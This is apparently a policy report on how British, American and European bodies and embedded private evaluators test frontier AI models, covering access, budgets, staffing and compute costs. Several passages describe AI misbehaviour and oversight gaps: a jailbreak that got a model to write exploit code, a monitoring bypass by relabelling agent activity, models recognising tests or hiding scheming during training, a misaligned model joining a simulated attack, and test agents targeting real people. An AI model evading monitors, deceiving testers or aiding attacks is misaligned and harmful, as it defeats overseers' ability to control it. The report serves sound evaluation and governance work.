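These tests most directly affect safeguards. Transformer reports that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos 5 and Fable 5, list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. Companies have good reason to fix such weaknesses, since attackers might find them too. But a list of findings does not show how much a company changed, or whether its own staff would have found the same weaknesses soon afterwards.

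Public bodies also use test results to give advice. After the Mythos Preview evaluation, UK AISI told organisations to install security updates promptly and control who can use their systems, and it works on such guidance with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. In the United States, CAISI has an agreement to help the General Services Administration evaluate AI systems for federal purchase. This could give its findings some of the influence that NIST's fingerprint tests have through government purchasing.

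Cases in which a public institute's test results stopped or delayed a release are harder to find. The American government did both in June 2026, but its own testers seem to have played little part.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations to use in defending their software. According to Anthropic, nobody who tested Fable 5 before its launch found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the safeguards that works for a wide range of harmful requests.

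Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower method that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. After the government learned of their report, Anthropic received an order under export control law at 5.21 p.m. on 12 June. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Because the company could not check its users' nationality, it shut off both models for everyone.

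Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the method gave attackers nothing new. When the company repeated the work with other models, weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same code. Anthropic obviously stood to benefit from this conclusion. Outsiders could not compare it with the government's findings, because the administration had reportedly told CAISI that month to stop publishing its assessments.

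Transformer describes the order as the result of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISI appears to have tested the model days before the order, and its head, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. The article concludes that the tests had little influence, though it relies partly on anonymous sources and the government has not explained its reasoning.

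CAISSI may have mattered more to the models' return. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon method more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocked more harmless programming requests. Anthropic says CAISSI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. But Transformer reports that the treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff had been pressing for the models' return, so the government might have lifted the controls without the tests.

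If CAISI did think the old safeguards were strong, the original order is harder to explain, though it could still have been reasonable. Officials may have had secret evidence, or may have wanted to act before they knew how serious the problem was. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the danger, so the company had to guess what to fix.

### The delay to GPT-5.6

The White House offices for cyber security and science policy asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 while the administration worked out how to test new models. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it offered the model to a small group of partners. Quartz (2026) reports that there were 20 partners and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's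 chief executive, told employees the government was approving access customer by customer.

OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, but RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default. OpenAI had seen Anthropic lose its newest models two weeks earlier, so refusing would have been risky.

The limits ended in July, and OpenAI announced that the model would become generally available on the 9th. A White House official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the government had not approved anything, because "no such permission is required or granted". The official cited an executive order of 2 June, in which the president ruled out mandatory licensing and asked companies to give the government early access voluntarily. Just Security argues that he could not have created a licensing system through this order without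 authority from an existing or new law.

### No defined test to pass

Reactors have a 2,200°F limit on cladding temperature, and windshear radars have an alert level of 0.13 on the F-factor. A company knows the requirement in advance, and the regulator cannot issue the licence or certificate until the company meets it. If the company and the regulator disagree, either can point to the figure.

No such figure exists for a frontier model in the United States or Britain. Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, and no rule determined whether that was too many. Nor did any rule determine whether the method Amazon's researchers used to get past Fable 5's safeguards was serious enough to justify a recall. UK AISI and CAISI can make better measurements, but these can't settle such cases until somebody with authority has chosen a limit.

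Anthropic has proposed part of a standard, with help from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use and how easily others could discover it. Like the F-factor for windshear, the score would let people compare the danger across products. Engineers can calculate the F-factor from the wind and the plane's speed, but people would have to judge most of the four qualities in the jailbreak score. The companies drafting the standard also sell the models, much as radar makers helped write the requirements for windshear detectors, although the FAA made the final rules for those.

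A fixed limit could quickly become outdated. By July 2026, four publicly released closed models had completed the test range The Last Ones, and UK AISI expects that ranges without defences will soon be too easy to show differences between the best models. A limit based on The Last Ones would have needed revision within months, whereas the temperature limit for reactor fuel has lasted since 1973. Regulators could instead keep the procedure fixed, requiring a current test by an independent body before each release, and update the tasks as models improve.

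The executive order of 2 June tells the Treasury and two security agencies to develop a classified test of hacking ability and to decide when a model counts as a "covered frontier model", according to a letter from the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026). This threshold would determine which models the government wants to see early, not which are safe enough to release. In early August the administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework for these models but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The think tank considers the framework voluntary in name only. A company might learn the government's expectations in private, but outside researchers cannot judge whether the tests measure the right dangers or whether the government treats every company alike.

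## Access to models: agreements, legal powers and limits

Evaluators can test an open-weight model without asking its developer, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists several Chinese models that METR assessed this way. To test a closed model, evaluators need the developer's cooperation, and the developer usually decides which version they test and for how long. The British and American institutes get this cooperation through voluntary agreements, while the European Commission has the legal power to demand it. Since autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have also agreed to let some private evaluators work inside their offices.

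### What each kind of access can show

| What the evaluator gets | What it can help establish |
|---|---|
| Ordinary queries to the public version | What users can get the model to do with its safeguards on |
| A version without safeguards | What the model could do for someone who defeated the safeguards or stole the weights |
| Reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards an answer | Whether the model considered cheating or suspected that it was in a test |
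| Fine-tuning, a short period of extra training | Whether the model has abilities it does not normally show, and how easily training can remove its safeguards |
| The weights | What happens inside the model as it answers, and which inputs are most likely to defeat its safeguards |
| Training records and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training | When a behaviour appeared and what in the training may have rewarded it |
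| Staff, documents and internal systems | How the company uses the model itself and whether its precautions work in practice |

An evaluator can have some of these without the others, for example interviews with staff but no weights.

Researchers call ordinary queries black-box access, because the tester sees only the inputs and outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that auditors also need access to the model's internal workings, called white-box access, and information about how the company built it. Without the weights, a tester has to find wording that defeats a safeguard by trial and error. A tester who has them can calculate how small changes to a request would alter the probability of a forbidden answer, then use a program to search for the most effective wording. Fine-tuning the model can also bring out harmful abilities that ordinary queries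 do not reveal.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum and argues that it has important strengths. Queries give evidence about the system itself rather than the company's description of it, and the same test still works after the company changes the model's design. The paper also claims that the results are sure to match the system's behaviour in practice, which is harder to defend now that models often recognise tests.

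### What queries miss

Queries are a poor way to find rare behaviour. Suppose a model tries to switch off its monitoring in 1 task out of 100,000. If a tester sets it 10,000 tasks, the chance of seeing this even once is:

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 0.10

If the company had records of 10 million tasks by the same model, they would contain about 100 attempts. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests using AI models to search such records and having people check a sample.

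Some behaviour is easier to see during training than afterwards. Charnock and colleagues cite research that found the rate at which OpenAI's o3 wrote about being tested rose from 2 per cent to over 20 per cent during one stage of training. They also cite a warning from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, that a model may show signs of scheming partway through training and later stop writing them down. A tester with only the final version could then miss them.

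Other faults are in the company's systems rather than the model. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the software that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. The software monitored only activity that it attributed to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Changing one setting gave an agent's activity a different label, so the software no longer monitored it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems, and questioning the model would not have revealed it.

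Working inside a company does not guarantee good access. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in, but they could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so many records to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

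Even a company's own staff can miss serious problems. Anthropic's automated tests did not detect severe misalignment (a tendency to pursue goals the developer did not intend) in a model called Hacker-Opus. In a simulation of the Hugging Face attack, the model showed a strong tendency to take part.

### Voluntary access in Britain and the United States

UK AISI needs developers' consent for its pre-release tests. It also says it has "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, which helps it support their safety decisions. The phrase could cover anything from occasional briefings to regular access to training records.

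The American institute signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and made further agreements in May 2026. NIST announced in 2024 that the institute would get access to major new models before and after release, and that there would be joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The announcement did not specify how long testers would have or whether they would see more than a model's answers.

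In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named the American and British institutes among its outside testers and said third-party assessors had received both early checkpoints and near-final versions of o3. OpenAI has given outside evaluators early checkpoints since GPT-4. Testing an early version gives the company more time to fix faults, but testers may then have to check whether those faults remain in the final version. For the Kimi K3 comparison, the two institutes also had American models with some safeguards switched off.

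A government can make a voluntary agreement in weeks, and a company that chose to take part may offer more than a law would require. But the company can also withhold a model it would rather not have tested, or allow only a few days for testing, and the institute has no legal remedy.

### The 30-day window

Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, sets out a more definite but still voluntary arrangement. Developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners, according to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). These partners get the model before the public does, to strengthen the security of important infrastructure. The government may therefore have access for more than 30 days before the public release.

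A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Thirty days is probably enough for established tests, since CAISSI took about a month to publish its assessment of GLM-5.2, whose weights it could download. But 30 days would leave little time to investigate a surprising result or check whether the developer's fix worked.

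The order does not specify whether the government should get a version without safeguards, reasoning traces or weights. It also covers models based on their hacking ability, as judged by the National Security Agency, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon might fall outside the framework. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that there are no public criteria for choosing the trusted partners.

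In return, the order gives companies some protection by making the government's access subject to appropriate requirements on confidentiality, cyber security, insider threats and intellectual property. But it creates no right that a company could enforce in court, so a company whose secrets leaked would have to rely on other laws or on its own agreement with the government.

### What the law can compel

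Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission require the developer of a general-purpose model to supply its technical documentation and any further information needed to check compliance. If that information is not enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations.

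Article 92 allows access through an online interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Source code alone reveals little about a language model, because most of its behaviour comes from its weights. The wording may well cover weights, but the Act does not name them, so a developer could dispute this. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

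The Commission has been able to enforce these provisions only since 2 August 2026, so it has had little time to open and finish an investigation. Developers of models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The threat of a fine may still affect negotiations, since a company that knows the Commission can demand access has more reason to offer it.

Charnock and colleagues note that companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice must ensure that qualified independent evaluators test their models. They also cite an Illinois law, SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to pay for a yearly independent audit. California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal AI use, normally every three months. None of these rules gives a public laboratory access to models for testing.

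### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. Sam Altman then made a similar promise for OpenAI. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work on these terms. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

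Three of the arrangements show how much the terms vary. Their details come from Sizov (2026) on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
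|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and duration | Six people, continuing | Six people, four months | Number not given, six weeks |
| Access | Roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models, with raw reasoning traces, and selected tests and records |
| What the company can have removed from reports | Narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
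| Other limits on publication | Comments on a redaction must not reveal what it hides | Nothing from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, and METR may comment publicly on whether a redaction was justified. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the consultancy Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

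METR will first look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve safety, so its role is closer to a contractor's than an auditor's.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Researchers made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits might leave Apollo unable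 to answer its main questions.

The restriction on conversations with staff could be serious. An employee might tell Apollo that a monitoring system often fails, but Apollo could not publish this unless OpenAI confirmed it or Apollo found other evidence. The rule keeps rumours out of reports, but it also gives OpenAI some control over whether unfavourable staff testimony is published. Apollo can at least disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm a claim.

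Redactions matter less if a trustworthy evaluator has seen what they hide. METR (2026) examined five redactions in Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developer. The stated reason for four of them was intellectual property, although METR judged that one of the four was only commercially sensitive. METR thought none of the five passages would have greatly improved the public's understanding of the risk. Outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment here, which is better than relying on Anthropic's.

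Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible for a flaw that criminals could exploit, provided it has a limit. No common standard settles such questions yet, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that none exists for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

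### Do private evaluators see more than governments?

Judging by the published terms, METR probably sees more of Anthropic's internal work than the British or American government does. METR had unusual access even before it began working inside the company. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided their most capable internal models, with raw reasoning traces, and answered a long questionnaire about how they used and monitored AI.

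Neither government has described anything like this, although UK AISI's "privileged access" might include some of it. The American order's 30-day window depends on a planned release, so it does not clearly cover a model that a company keeps for its own use. The Hugging Face break-in involved such internal models.

Governments may have secret access to models. They can also compare a model's answers with classified knowledge about weapons or software flaws, which METR would not normally have. A government tester with ordinary queries and relevant classified knowledge might learn more about a model's hacking or biological weapons capabilities than a private evaluator working inside the company.

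Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. This describes METR's legal position fairly, but METR can publish its findings, and a company that expelled its evaluators after a bad report would have to explain why. The greater weakness is that nobody outside the company is required to act on the report.

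Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board and, if that fails, to a government body. Under the agreement with Transluce, the unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the published terms do not mention sending it to any government. A regulator may therefore have to work from the redacted version.

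### Theft, trade secrets and delay

Companies have good reasons to limit access. A company could never get stolen weights back, and every outside organisation with access gives thieves another way in. Testers can also make mistakes, as UK AISI did in its July tests.

Few tests require a copy of the weights to leave the company. An evaluator can fine-tune a model or study its internal workings on the company's computers. Charnock and colleagues argue that this can be safer than remote testing, which often involves sending passwords or other credentials over the internet. They point to the European Central Bank, whose inspectors work in locked rooms at the banks they examine, with read-only access to the banks' systems. NASA's engineers accepted similar conditions when they read Toyota's source code on the company's premises.

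Trade secrets are harder to protect, because evaluators remember what they learn. A resident evaluator may also overhear plans that have nothing to do with safety. Companies can restrict evaluators to relevant systems, check their notes before they leave the building and make them wait before joining a competitor. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. An evaluator under such a rule could pose less risk than an employee who is free to join a rival.

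A company may also worry that an honest report could be used against it in court. A federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. If access is voluntary, a company that invites scrutiny takes a risk that a more secretive competitor avoids. A law requiring all frontier developers to provide access would remove that competitor's advantage.

Delay is a reasonable objection to a long test just before release, when a company could lose its lead in a month. The objection is weaker for earlier access, because evaluators can test checkpoints while training continues. Resident evaluators will also already know the systems when something goes wrong. Poor safety causes delays too. OpenAI reported that the Hugging Face incident temporarily slowed its model development and "incurred great cost".

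### How older regulators get access

A company that wants a reactor licence must give the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) the data behind its safety analysis, because the NRC can refuse the licence without it. The NRC also keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and its regulations require the owner to give them office space and the same access as regular employees. Anthropic has given METR similar office space and access, and compares the arrangement to that of resident bank examiners. Unlike a bank examiner's access, however, METR's depends on the company's goodwill.

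NIST has no legal power over face recognition firms, but they give it working software because many customers expect to see a NIST result. A frontier developer would find this harder to accept, because a working copy of its model would include the weights. Testing the model on the developer's servers instead would expose NIST's questions. According to NIST, CAISI has a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops ways to analyse data without handing it over. These methods might eventually help to protect both the questions and the weights.

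Customers do not yet insist on a CAISI test as they do on NIST's face recognition results. The US government could change this by buying only models whose developers have given CAISI a version without safeguards and enough time to test it. Such a rule would not need a licensing system, but it would do little about companies that can manage without government customers, or about models that companies never sell.

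## Money, staff and computing power

An evaluator with good access to a model still has to pay people to test it and buy the computing power to run it. UK AISI can afford much more of both than CAISSI, even though CAISSI's government is far richer and most of the models the two institutes test before release are American.

### What the institutes have to spend

Published figures for CAISSI's budget appear to conflict. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. Transformer counted about $15 million in July 2026 and gave UK AISI almost six times as much. The difference is a loan. According to the think tank IFP, Congress appropriated $10 million for fiscal year 2026, and the government's Technology Modernization Fund lent another $10 million spread over 2025 and 2026:

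$10 million + ($10 million ÷ 2) = $15 million

UK AISI reports a budget of £66 million a year, or about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound. That is 5.9 times the larger American figure of about $15 million and 8.8 times the smaller one of about $10 million, so both comparisons are roughly right. The smaller figure better reflects what CAISI can count on, because the loan covers only two years.

| Body | Money | Staff | Main source of money |
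|---|---|---|---|
| NRC research office, 2013 | About $50 million a year for contracts | About 240 | Fees from nuclear companies |
| NIST's main research account, 2026 | About $1.1 billion a year | – | Congress |
| CAISSI, fiscal year 2026 | $10 million, plus about $5 million from the loan | Probably fewer than 70 | Congress |
| UK AISI, 2026 | £66 million a year | About 200, more than 100 of them technical | A government department |

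The British total comes from a June 2026 job advertisement by the AI Security Institute (AISI), *Director AISI*. The American total is an estimate based on Transformer's report that AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

UK AISI now has nearly as many people as the NRC's research office had in 2013. But the NRC's office could also send work to laboratories that had spent decades building test rigs and computer codes, and it studied a technology that changed slowly. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending on its institute as a share of the government budget.

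### Who pays

Congress requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to recover most of its budget from the companies it regulates, through annual fees and hourly charges. A company pays for a review whether or not it likes the result, and more applications bring in more money for staff. The drawback is that the NRC's income depends on the size of the industry it oversees.

CAISI issues no licences, so it can't charge applicants fees. Like NASA and the rest of NIST, it depends on Congress for funding. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that it received $10 million a year from fiscal year 2024 to 2026. Its job became much harder over that period, as the best models went from failing UK AISI's expert-level hacking tasks to completing most of them.

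For fiscal year 2027 the administration asked Congress for $27 million, mostly to expand the testing of new American and Chinese models, and a House bill would provide $20 million a year. IFP estimates that CAISI would need $26 million a year for a minimal version of its work and $84 million to do everything the administration has asked of it. Without waiting for Congress, NIST's leaders can redirect roughly 70 per cent of the agency's main research account, or about $770 million. Providing the full $84 million would take 11 per cent of that, at the expense of NIST's other laboratories.

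IFP also suggests that other agencies could buy evaluations from CAISSI, though it considers this a stopgap. The NRC's research office works similarly, since the agency's regulatory offices request most of its projects. Research is more likely to be used when a customer has requested it, but customers rarely pay for research into a danger nobody has noticed yet.

In Britain the money comes from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The £66 million is about 6 per cent of the department's day-to-day budget for 2025–26, which the department puts at £1,177.5 million. AISI says it has long-term funding commitments. AISI does not depend on a separate vote in Parliament each year, but a new minister with other priorities could still shrink it.

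### Pay

The top grade on the standard US federal pay scale, GS-15, paid at most $195,200 in Washington in 2025. IFP thinks CAISI's scientists and engineers need at least GS-15 pay and that senior researchers need more, which NIST can offer under special hiring rules. IFP estimates that each employee would cost about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computing.

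Technical salaries at the UK's AI Security Institute mostly run from £65,000 to £145,000, according to its *Expression of Interest*. These salaries combine ordinary civil service pay with a technical allowance. At the highest level, the base salary is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. The government also contributes 28.97 per cent of the base salary to the employee's pension, about £21,600 at that level, but nothing on the allowance.

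The top salary converts to about $193,000, close to the GS-15 maximum. It is also well above the bottom of the director's pay range, which runs from £100,000 to £162,500. In June 2026 The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, offered £45,505 to £51,465 for a two-year post in cyber security. UK AISI can therefore outbid other public bodies, at least for some posts. It still pays less than the private sector (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

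National laboratories such as Oak Ridge and Sandia have more freedom to set pay because their engineers work for the contractor that runs the laboratory and are not on the federal pay scale. The contractor can offer more for scarce skills if its sponsor will cover the cost.

### Hiring quickly and for short periods

AI specialists expect to start work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). British law normally requires the civil service to hire through fair and open competition, which takes much longer. The commission enforces this rule, and in 2024 UK AISI asked it for help.

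The commission gave UK AISI "class approvals", which let the institute fill certain kinds of post without open competition and without asking permission for each hire. In return, the institute had to put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews and report regularly on whom it hired. The commission also publishes the names of people appointed at senior pay levels or grades.

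The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 appointments at UK AISI between April and October 2025. The appointees include heads of testing and alignment, a chief information security officer and several software engineers. All 15 appointments are for 24 months, so most will end during 2027 unless the institute extends them or finds another way to keep the staff.

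Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that the experts CAISSI needs could easily earn more elsewhere, and that they should come for "tours of duty". Short appointments bring in people who know how the newest models work, often because they helped build them. Jade Leung, who was UK AISI's chief technology officer, had led OpenAI's governance team, and Paul Christiano, CAISSI's head of AI safety, had led alignment work there. Hiring from AI companies raises questions about independence, but a body that refused to do so would have few experienced candidates.

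When staff leave after a short time, an institution loses knowledge. NRC staff can use the same computer codes for decades and learn where the codes go wrong, but an engineer who leaves UK AISI after two years takes away much of what they learned about why a test gave strange results.

Both institutes have also changed leaders often. CAISSI's director lost the job within days of starting in April 2026, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since. In September, the Cabinet Office announced that Jade Leung had been appointed vice-chair of UK AISI (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The institute's careers page now describes Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist. By the end of November, its directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed a letter to the prime minister that month.

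UK AISI can hire technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas, but security vetting is harder to arrange. The ordinary levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. A researcher who has just arrived from California could test a model's hacking ability but might have to wait years to see the most secret intelligence about real attacks.

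### Why a cheap test can mislead

Computing power limits what even a well-staffed institute can learn, because every token an agent uses costs money. UK AISI's study of token limits, published in July 2026, found that tests with a low limit can miss most of what a model can do.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the institute gave ten models 71 capture-the-flag hacking tasks, with five attempts at each task and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The software showed a model whether it had succeeded but gave no hints about partial progress. The researchers then calculated what each model would have scored if they had stopped it earlier.

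They expressed the results as a time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person would need) that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports these figures for the best current models:

| Limit per attempt | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 2.5 million tokens | About 2 hours |
| 50 million tokens | About 14 hours |

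A government that saw only the result of the cheaper test would think the model could do a morning's worth of hacking, when it could do nearly two days' worth. About 8 per cent of the tasks needed at least 10 million tokens.

UK AISI found that models need roughly five to ten times as many tokens for a task that takes a person ten times as long, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest and most worrying tasks first. No model finished The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, with a limit below 30 million tokens.

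A low token limit also makes progress look slower, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the previous year, the time horizon rose about 60 per cent faster with the 50-million-token limit than with the 2.5-million-token one.

Even 14 hours may be too low, because all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit. But the figure comes from a curve fitted to the results, and the human times behind it are partly estimates.

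Extra computing power does not help on every test. McFadyen and colleagues also tested six models on other subjects. On a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million added about 12 percentage points to scores. On medical questions, a far larger increase added almost nothing. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports a similar split within cyber security, where more spending raised scores on a test of attack but did not meaningfully improve them on a test of defence. A tester with little money should therefore find out which tests a higher limit helps with before paying for it.

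### What a thorough test might cost

If every attempt in UK AISI's hacking study had reached its limit, each model would have used:

71 tasks × 5 attempts × 50 million tokens = 17.75 billion tokens

Companies charge less for tokens that a model reads than for those it writes. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) lists GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, at $0.75 per million tokens read and $4.50 per million written. The bill would be about $13,000 if the model only read and $80,000 if it only wrote. Agents mostly reread their own earlier work, so the actual bill would probably be closer to the lower figure, although larger models usually cost more per token.

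Real attempts often stop early because the model succeeds. *Recent Frontier Models Scale Successfully with Massive Inference Budgets*, an outside summary of earlier UK AISI research, puts the average attempt at about $10 and the most expensive at $60. 355 attempts would cost about $3,600 at the average price and $21,300 at the highest, which is less than one CAISSI employee costs in a month.

The cost rises quickly as tasks get harder. UK AISI estimates that work which would take a person a week can need billions of tokens. If an institute set 100 such tasks, with five attempts at each and 1 billion tokens per attempt, it would use 500 billion tokens, which would cost $375,000 at GPT-5.4 mini's lower price. Testing a model once at ten times that price would cost $3.75 million, and the institute might want to repeat the test on a version without safeguards.

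IFP's plans for CAISSI set computing at 8 per cent of the cost of staff and overheads, or about $5.7 million a year in the $84 million plan and $1.8 million in the $26 million plan. The single test above would cost two-thirds of the computing budget in the larger plan and twice the computing budget in the smaller one.

A developer can let an institute use its model for free, but then has some control over how thorough the test is. Public computers solve only part of this problem. UK AISI has priority access to British machines worth more than £1.5 billion, which it can use to run open-weight models and its own experiments, but it cannot run a closed model on them unless the developer hands over the weights.

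Better statistics can save money too. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a UK AISI tool that stops repeating a question once the result is precise enough. In a trial with 200 questions, each due to be asked ten times, the tool cut 57 to 97 per cent of the planned attempts without changing the overall conclusions. It is more cautious about stopping when a model almost always fails, because a rare success may be the most important result. It helps less with week-long tasks, where the main expense is the length of each attempt and there are few repeats to cut.

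### What to do, borrow and buy

A small institute can get the most from its staff by working on questions that companies cannot answer or have little reason to. IFP would have CAISSI do little general capability testing, because industry already does that well, and put more staff on hidden backdoors, weapons and hacking.

IFP also assumes that most of CAISSI's tests could run for many years before needing major changes, which would free their designers for other work. UK AISI's experience with The Last Ones suggests that hacking tests, at least, need changing sooner, because several more models could finish it within months of the first model to do so. If an institute moved its designers to other work, every leading model would soon be able to pass its tests.

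Sharing tools reduces this burden. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, UK AISI's testing software. This lets them spend their time writing tasks instead of building the software to run them. Using the same software also makes their results easier to compare, though a fault in Inspect could affect all of those results.

Some knowledge has to come from elsewhere in government. IFP expects CAISSI to develop its tests for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons with the Department of Energy and the Department of Homeland Security, which already employ the specialists. For hacking tests, an institute might get unpublished software flaws from a security service. Buying a single flaw on the open market could cost more than running the capture-the-flag study on a typical model.

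UK AISI also needed help to make its own tests safe. After its agents targeted real people in July 2026, it paused its riskiest hacking tests and moved several teams onto security work, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre. It resumed most testing around the start of October, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). An institute of 40 people would have had trouble sparing several teams and might have had to pause testing for longer.

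Institutes can more easily pay outside teams for research. UK AISI's Alignment Project has awarded more than £27 million to over 60 outside teams, an average of about £450,000 each. An institute can also hire contractors to write tasks or build simulated networks. But it needs its own staff to read the records of a test and decide whether the model succeeded, cheated, or failed because of a faulty question. IFP notes that these records can run to hundreds of pages. An institute that leaves all of them to a contractor will struggle to tell when the contractor is wrong.

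## Independence from firms, politicians and security agencies

The people who fund a public laboratory, or supply what it tests, can pressure it over its results. Politicians have done this to NIST, and an intelligence agency probably has too. The first case concerned a packet of salts for car batteries and began in 1953, when NIST was still called the National Bureau of Standards.

### The battery additive AD-X2

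Car batteries fail partly because hard crystals of lead sulphate build up on their plates. From the 1920s, small firms sold powders that supposedly fixed this, but the Bureau found them useless. In the late 1940s Jess Ritchie, a Californian businessman, began selling one called AD-X2. Analysis showed a familiar mixture of magnesium sulphate and sodium sulphate, but Ritchie insisted his product was different. The Bureau tested it repeatedly, once in collaboration with Ritchie, and found no effect.

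Many customers were nevertheless happy with the additive. Martin (2025), a historian of science, reports the Bureau's explanation that the instructions told users to clean the terminals, top up the liquid and charge the battery slowly, which can revive a weak battery without any additive.

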